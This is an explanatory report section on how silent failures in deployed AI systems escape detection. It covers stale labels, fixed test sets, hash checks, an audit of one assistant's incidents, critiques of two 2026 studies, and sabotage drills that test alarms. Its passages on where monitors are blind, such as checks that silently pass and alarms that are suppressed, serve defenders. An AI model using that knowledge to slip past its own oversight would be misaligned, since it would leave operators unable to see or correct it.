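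Late labels can also be incomplete in a way that makes the model look more accurate than it is. A bank that blocks a payment may never learn whether it was genuine. A clerk who believes a false invoice won't report it, so the messages that deceive both the email filter and the reader are the least likely to be labelled. More complaints of the usual kind would not reveal these messages, so the company would have to investigate every message in a random sample, including those that nobody suspects.

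### Test messages and file checks

Another way to get labels is to use inputs whose answers the company already knows. Suppose the filter's operators keep 5,000 old malicious messages and run them through it every night. As long as the weights and software stay the same, each message should get exactly the same score as the night before. A single different score would be worth investigating, even if it didn't change a verdict. The test could reveal a swapped model file or a faulty processor long before average accuracy changed noticeably. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so their operators have to compare averages over many answers, which is less sensitive.

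The nightly test still gives perfect results after the attack on the filter, because the criminals changed their messages while the filter and the 5,000 old messages used in the test stayed the same. A fixed test can show that the model hasn't changed since yesterday, but it can't detect changes in the incoming mail.

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes two other ways fixed tests become misleading. The test cases may have leaked into the training data, so the model has in effect seen the answers. They may also differ from what people now ask. Regularly replacing some cases helps with both problems but makes it harder to compare results from month to month. Operators can keep one fixed set to detect changes in the model and a second, regularly updated set to measure how well it handles current work.

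Some tests can detect errors even when nobody knows the correct answer. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) describes a service that decided whether employees could access files. Requests came through a web page or directly from other software, and the model sometimes decided the same request differently depending on the route. Each route looked acceptable when engineers examined it separately. They found the fault by sending identical requests through both routes, since two contradictory decisions can't both be right. This test misses any mistake that the model makes on both routes.

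Integrity checks are the most exact of these monitors and the narrowest. They compare the hash of a file of weights or training data with a recorded hash, which the company should store where someone who tampers with the file can't replace it. A file passes if it hasn't changed since the company recorded its hash, so the filter that the criminals fooled would pass, and so would a dataset that was already poisoned by then.

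Companies can apply the same idea to settings. One job was fully built but never ran because nobody had scheduled it, so Wu wrote a program that compares the list of what should be running on the assistant with what is running. The program also used to correct the differences it found, but a bug made it create the same duplicate schedule entry three times. Wu now has it only report differences.

Checks on data passed between programs often cover only its format. In another of Pandey's examples, a service that supplied customer profiles became too slow. The system substituted saved or default values, which had the right format but lacked important fields, and it approved some requests it should have refused. The logs showed no failures. Pandey recommends marking each reply as complete, partial or failed, and raising an alarm when partial replies become more common. This is a good defence because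 it detects missing information directly, without waiting for accuracy to fall.

### What the 2026 studies add

Wu also examined how well a large set of checks had worked in practice. For each of the first 15 incidents in the assistant, Wu asked whether the automatic audit that existed before the incident could have caught it, and whether the checks added afterwards would stop a similar one.

| Result | Incidents out of 15 |
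|---|---|
| The existing audit would have fully prevented it | 0 |
| The existing audit gave a partial warning | 2 |
| The checks added later block at least half of that class of failure | 13 |
| The audit missed it because nobody had considered that kind of problem | 12 |

Wu summarises the third row as an 87% rate of blocking regressions. For 13 of the 15 incidents, the people who wrote the new checks judged that the checks cover at least half of the related failures. This does not mean that the checks block 87% of recurrences. The zero and the unit tests' poor record both look worse than they are, because the study includes only incidents that had already got past every automatic indicator.

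Running the existing checks more often would have made no difference to the 12 incidents in the last row. Automatic checks can be very effective, though, once somebody has understood a failure. Two days after Wu fixed a missing line of code in one place, the same mistake appeared in eight other places. But Wu recorded no recurrence of any type of mistake that was covered by an automatic search of the whole codebase.

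*Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj's study of failures across many organisations, uses its title to mean that a system is failing while its measurements look the same as a healthy system's, and no other signal in use reveals the difference. The blindness is incidental when a suitable measurement exists but nobody has installed it, as when a chatbot's operator doesn't compare its claims with the company's written policy. It is structural when none of the available signals could reveal the failure. The email filter's five extra misses are structurally hidden from a monitor that records only scores. They would become detectable in principle if the company started labelling a random sample of mail, though this would be very expensive.

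Of the 36 publicly documented incidents Bajaj collected, 19 (53%) were silent, meaning that no alert went off and someone discovered the problem through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. None of the four infrastructure failures were silent, compared with eight of the 13 incidents involving safety or legal compliance.

The 53% is weak evidence of how common silent failures are. Five of the 19 silent incidents were failures of evaluation itself, which Bajaj treats as silent by definition. Without that category the share is 14 out of 31, or 45%. Bajaj chose and labelled the incidents, and drew partly on the inquiry into Horizon, which was conventional accounting software. A second person classified 20 of them and agreed every time, but that exercise tested the type of failure and not whether it was silent. Court cases and newspapers also record mainly failures that did serious harm,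 so the true share could be higher or lower. (The full dataset has another 14 incidents that Bajaj constructed as composites. The 53% rightly leaves them out.)

Bajaj discloses that the second person was Pandey, whose study Bajaj also cites as support. According to Bajaj, Pandey found empirically that no standard measure detects more than two of seven types of failure in AI agents, and reported a case in which accuracy stayed flat while the variety of outputs collapsed. Both results are weaker than this description suggests. The first comes from a table in which Pandey judged what each measure would detect.

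The second comes from a simulation of five weeks of recommendations. Pandey set the accuracy at between 0.86 and 0.88 and drew 100 outputs a week, from 20 categories at first and from three by the end. The diversity score is the number of categories divided by the number of outputs, so it fell from 0.200 (20/100) to 0.030 (3/100). The simulation shows that the score falls when outputs become less varied, but it can't show that accuracy stays flat when this happens in a real system, because Pandey fixed the accuracy in advance.

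Pandey admits that the experiments contain no production data. The study also describes failures in large deployed systems, but these accounts are one engineer's recollections and include no figures that others could check. In one, a recommendation system became repetitive and nobody confirmed the problem for one to two weeks. In another, a system trained to earn clicks drifted towards sensational material for several weeks while every short-term measure looked healthy. Both accounts are plausible and fit the better-documented cases at OpenAI and Anthropic.

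### Breaking a system to test its alarms

A monitor is software too, and it can fail silently. In Wu's assistant, 67 of the automatic checks did nothing for months. The program that ran them looked for their code in the wrong field of a file, so it ran an empty instruction for each check and recorded a pass. A second program summarised the results, but it counted only checks that had reported a failure, so it ignored checks that crashed and reported that everything was in order.

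The monitoring program once stopped for seven days, and no one noticed because nothing was monitoring it. In another incident, the service that carried the assistant's messages was down for nine hours while three alarms failed. A rule against disturbing the owner at night suppressed the first, the second wrote a warning to a log without sending it to anyone, and the third, a restart program, reported success without checking that the restart had worked. Wu now requires alarms about a service to use a route that does not depend on that service.

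Using a language model as the monitor doesn't remove the problem. Wu had one review the previous day's messages, and it found real faults, including a fabrication. But it had its own bugs, one of which made it report that a complete message had been cut off.

Since a broken monitor and a healthy system can produce the same readings, engineers have to create a failure and see whether the alarm goes off. Wu calls this sabotage validation. For every new check, someone introduces the fault it is meant to catch, confirms that the check fails, and then removes the fault. Wu discovered the 67 empty checks this way, when a new one kept passing after it should have failed.

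In a larger exercise, Wu introduced 16 faults, ten copied from past incidents and six aimed at suspected weak points. The checks eventually caught all 16, but only after Wu added new checks in response to earlier misses. This result therefore shows that those checks work, but gives little evidence about faults that nobody has thought of.

The company with the email filter could send 100 disarmed malicious messages to test accounts every day. Because it knows that all of them are malicious, it can count the misses exactly. If the catch rate fell from 98% to 90%, the company could usually detect the drop within two days, using about 130 planted messages from before the change and 130 from after it. Detecting the fall to 97.5% would still take 13,800 messages in each period, or 138 days' worth at that rate. The planted messages must also resemble what criminals are sending now, or the filter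 may stop all of them while it misses the real ones.

To test the monitoring as well, the company could run a deliberately weakened filter on a copy of the day's mail, where its mistakes can't affect anyone, and time how long the staff take to respond. The drill should test the staff's response as well as the alarm. OpenAI's security tool did raise an alert two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, so it would have passed a drill that checked only the tool.
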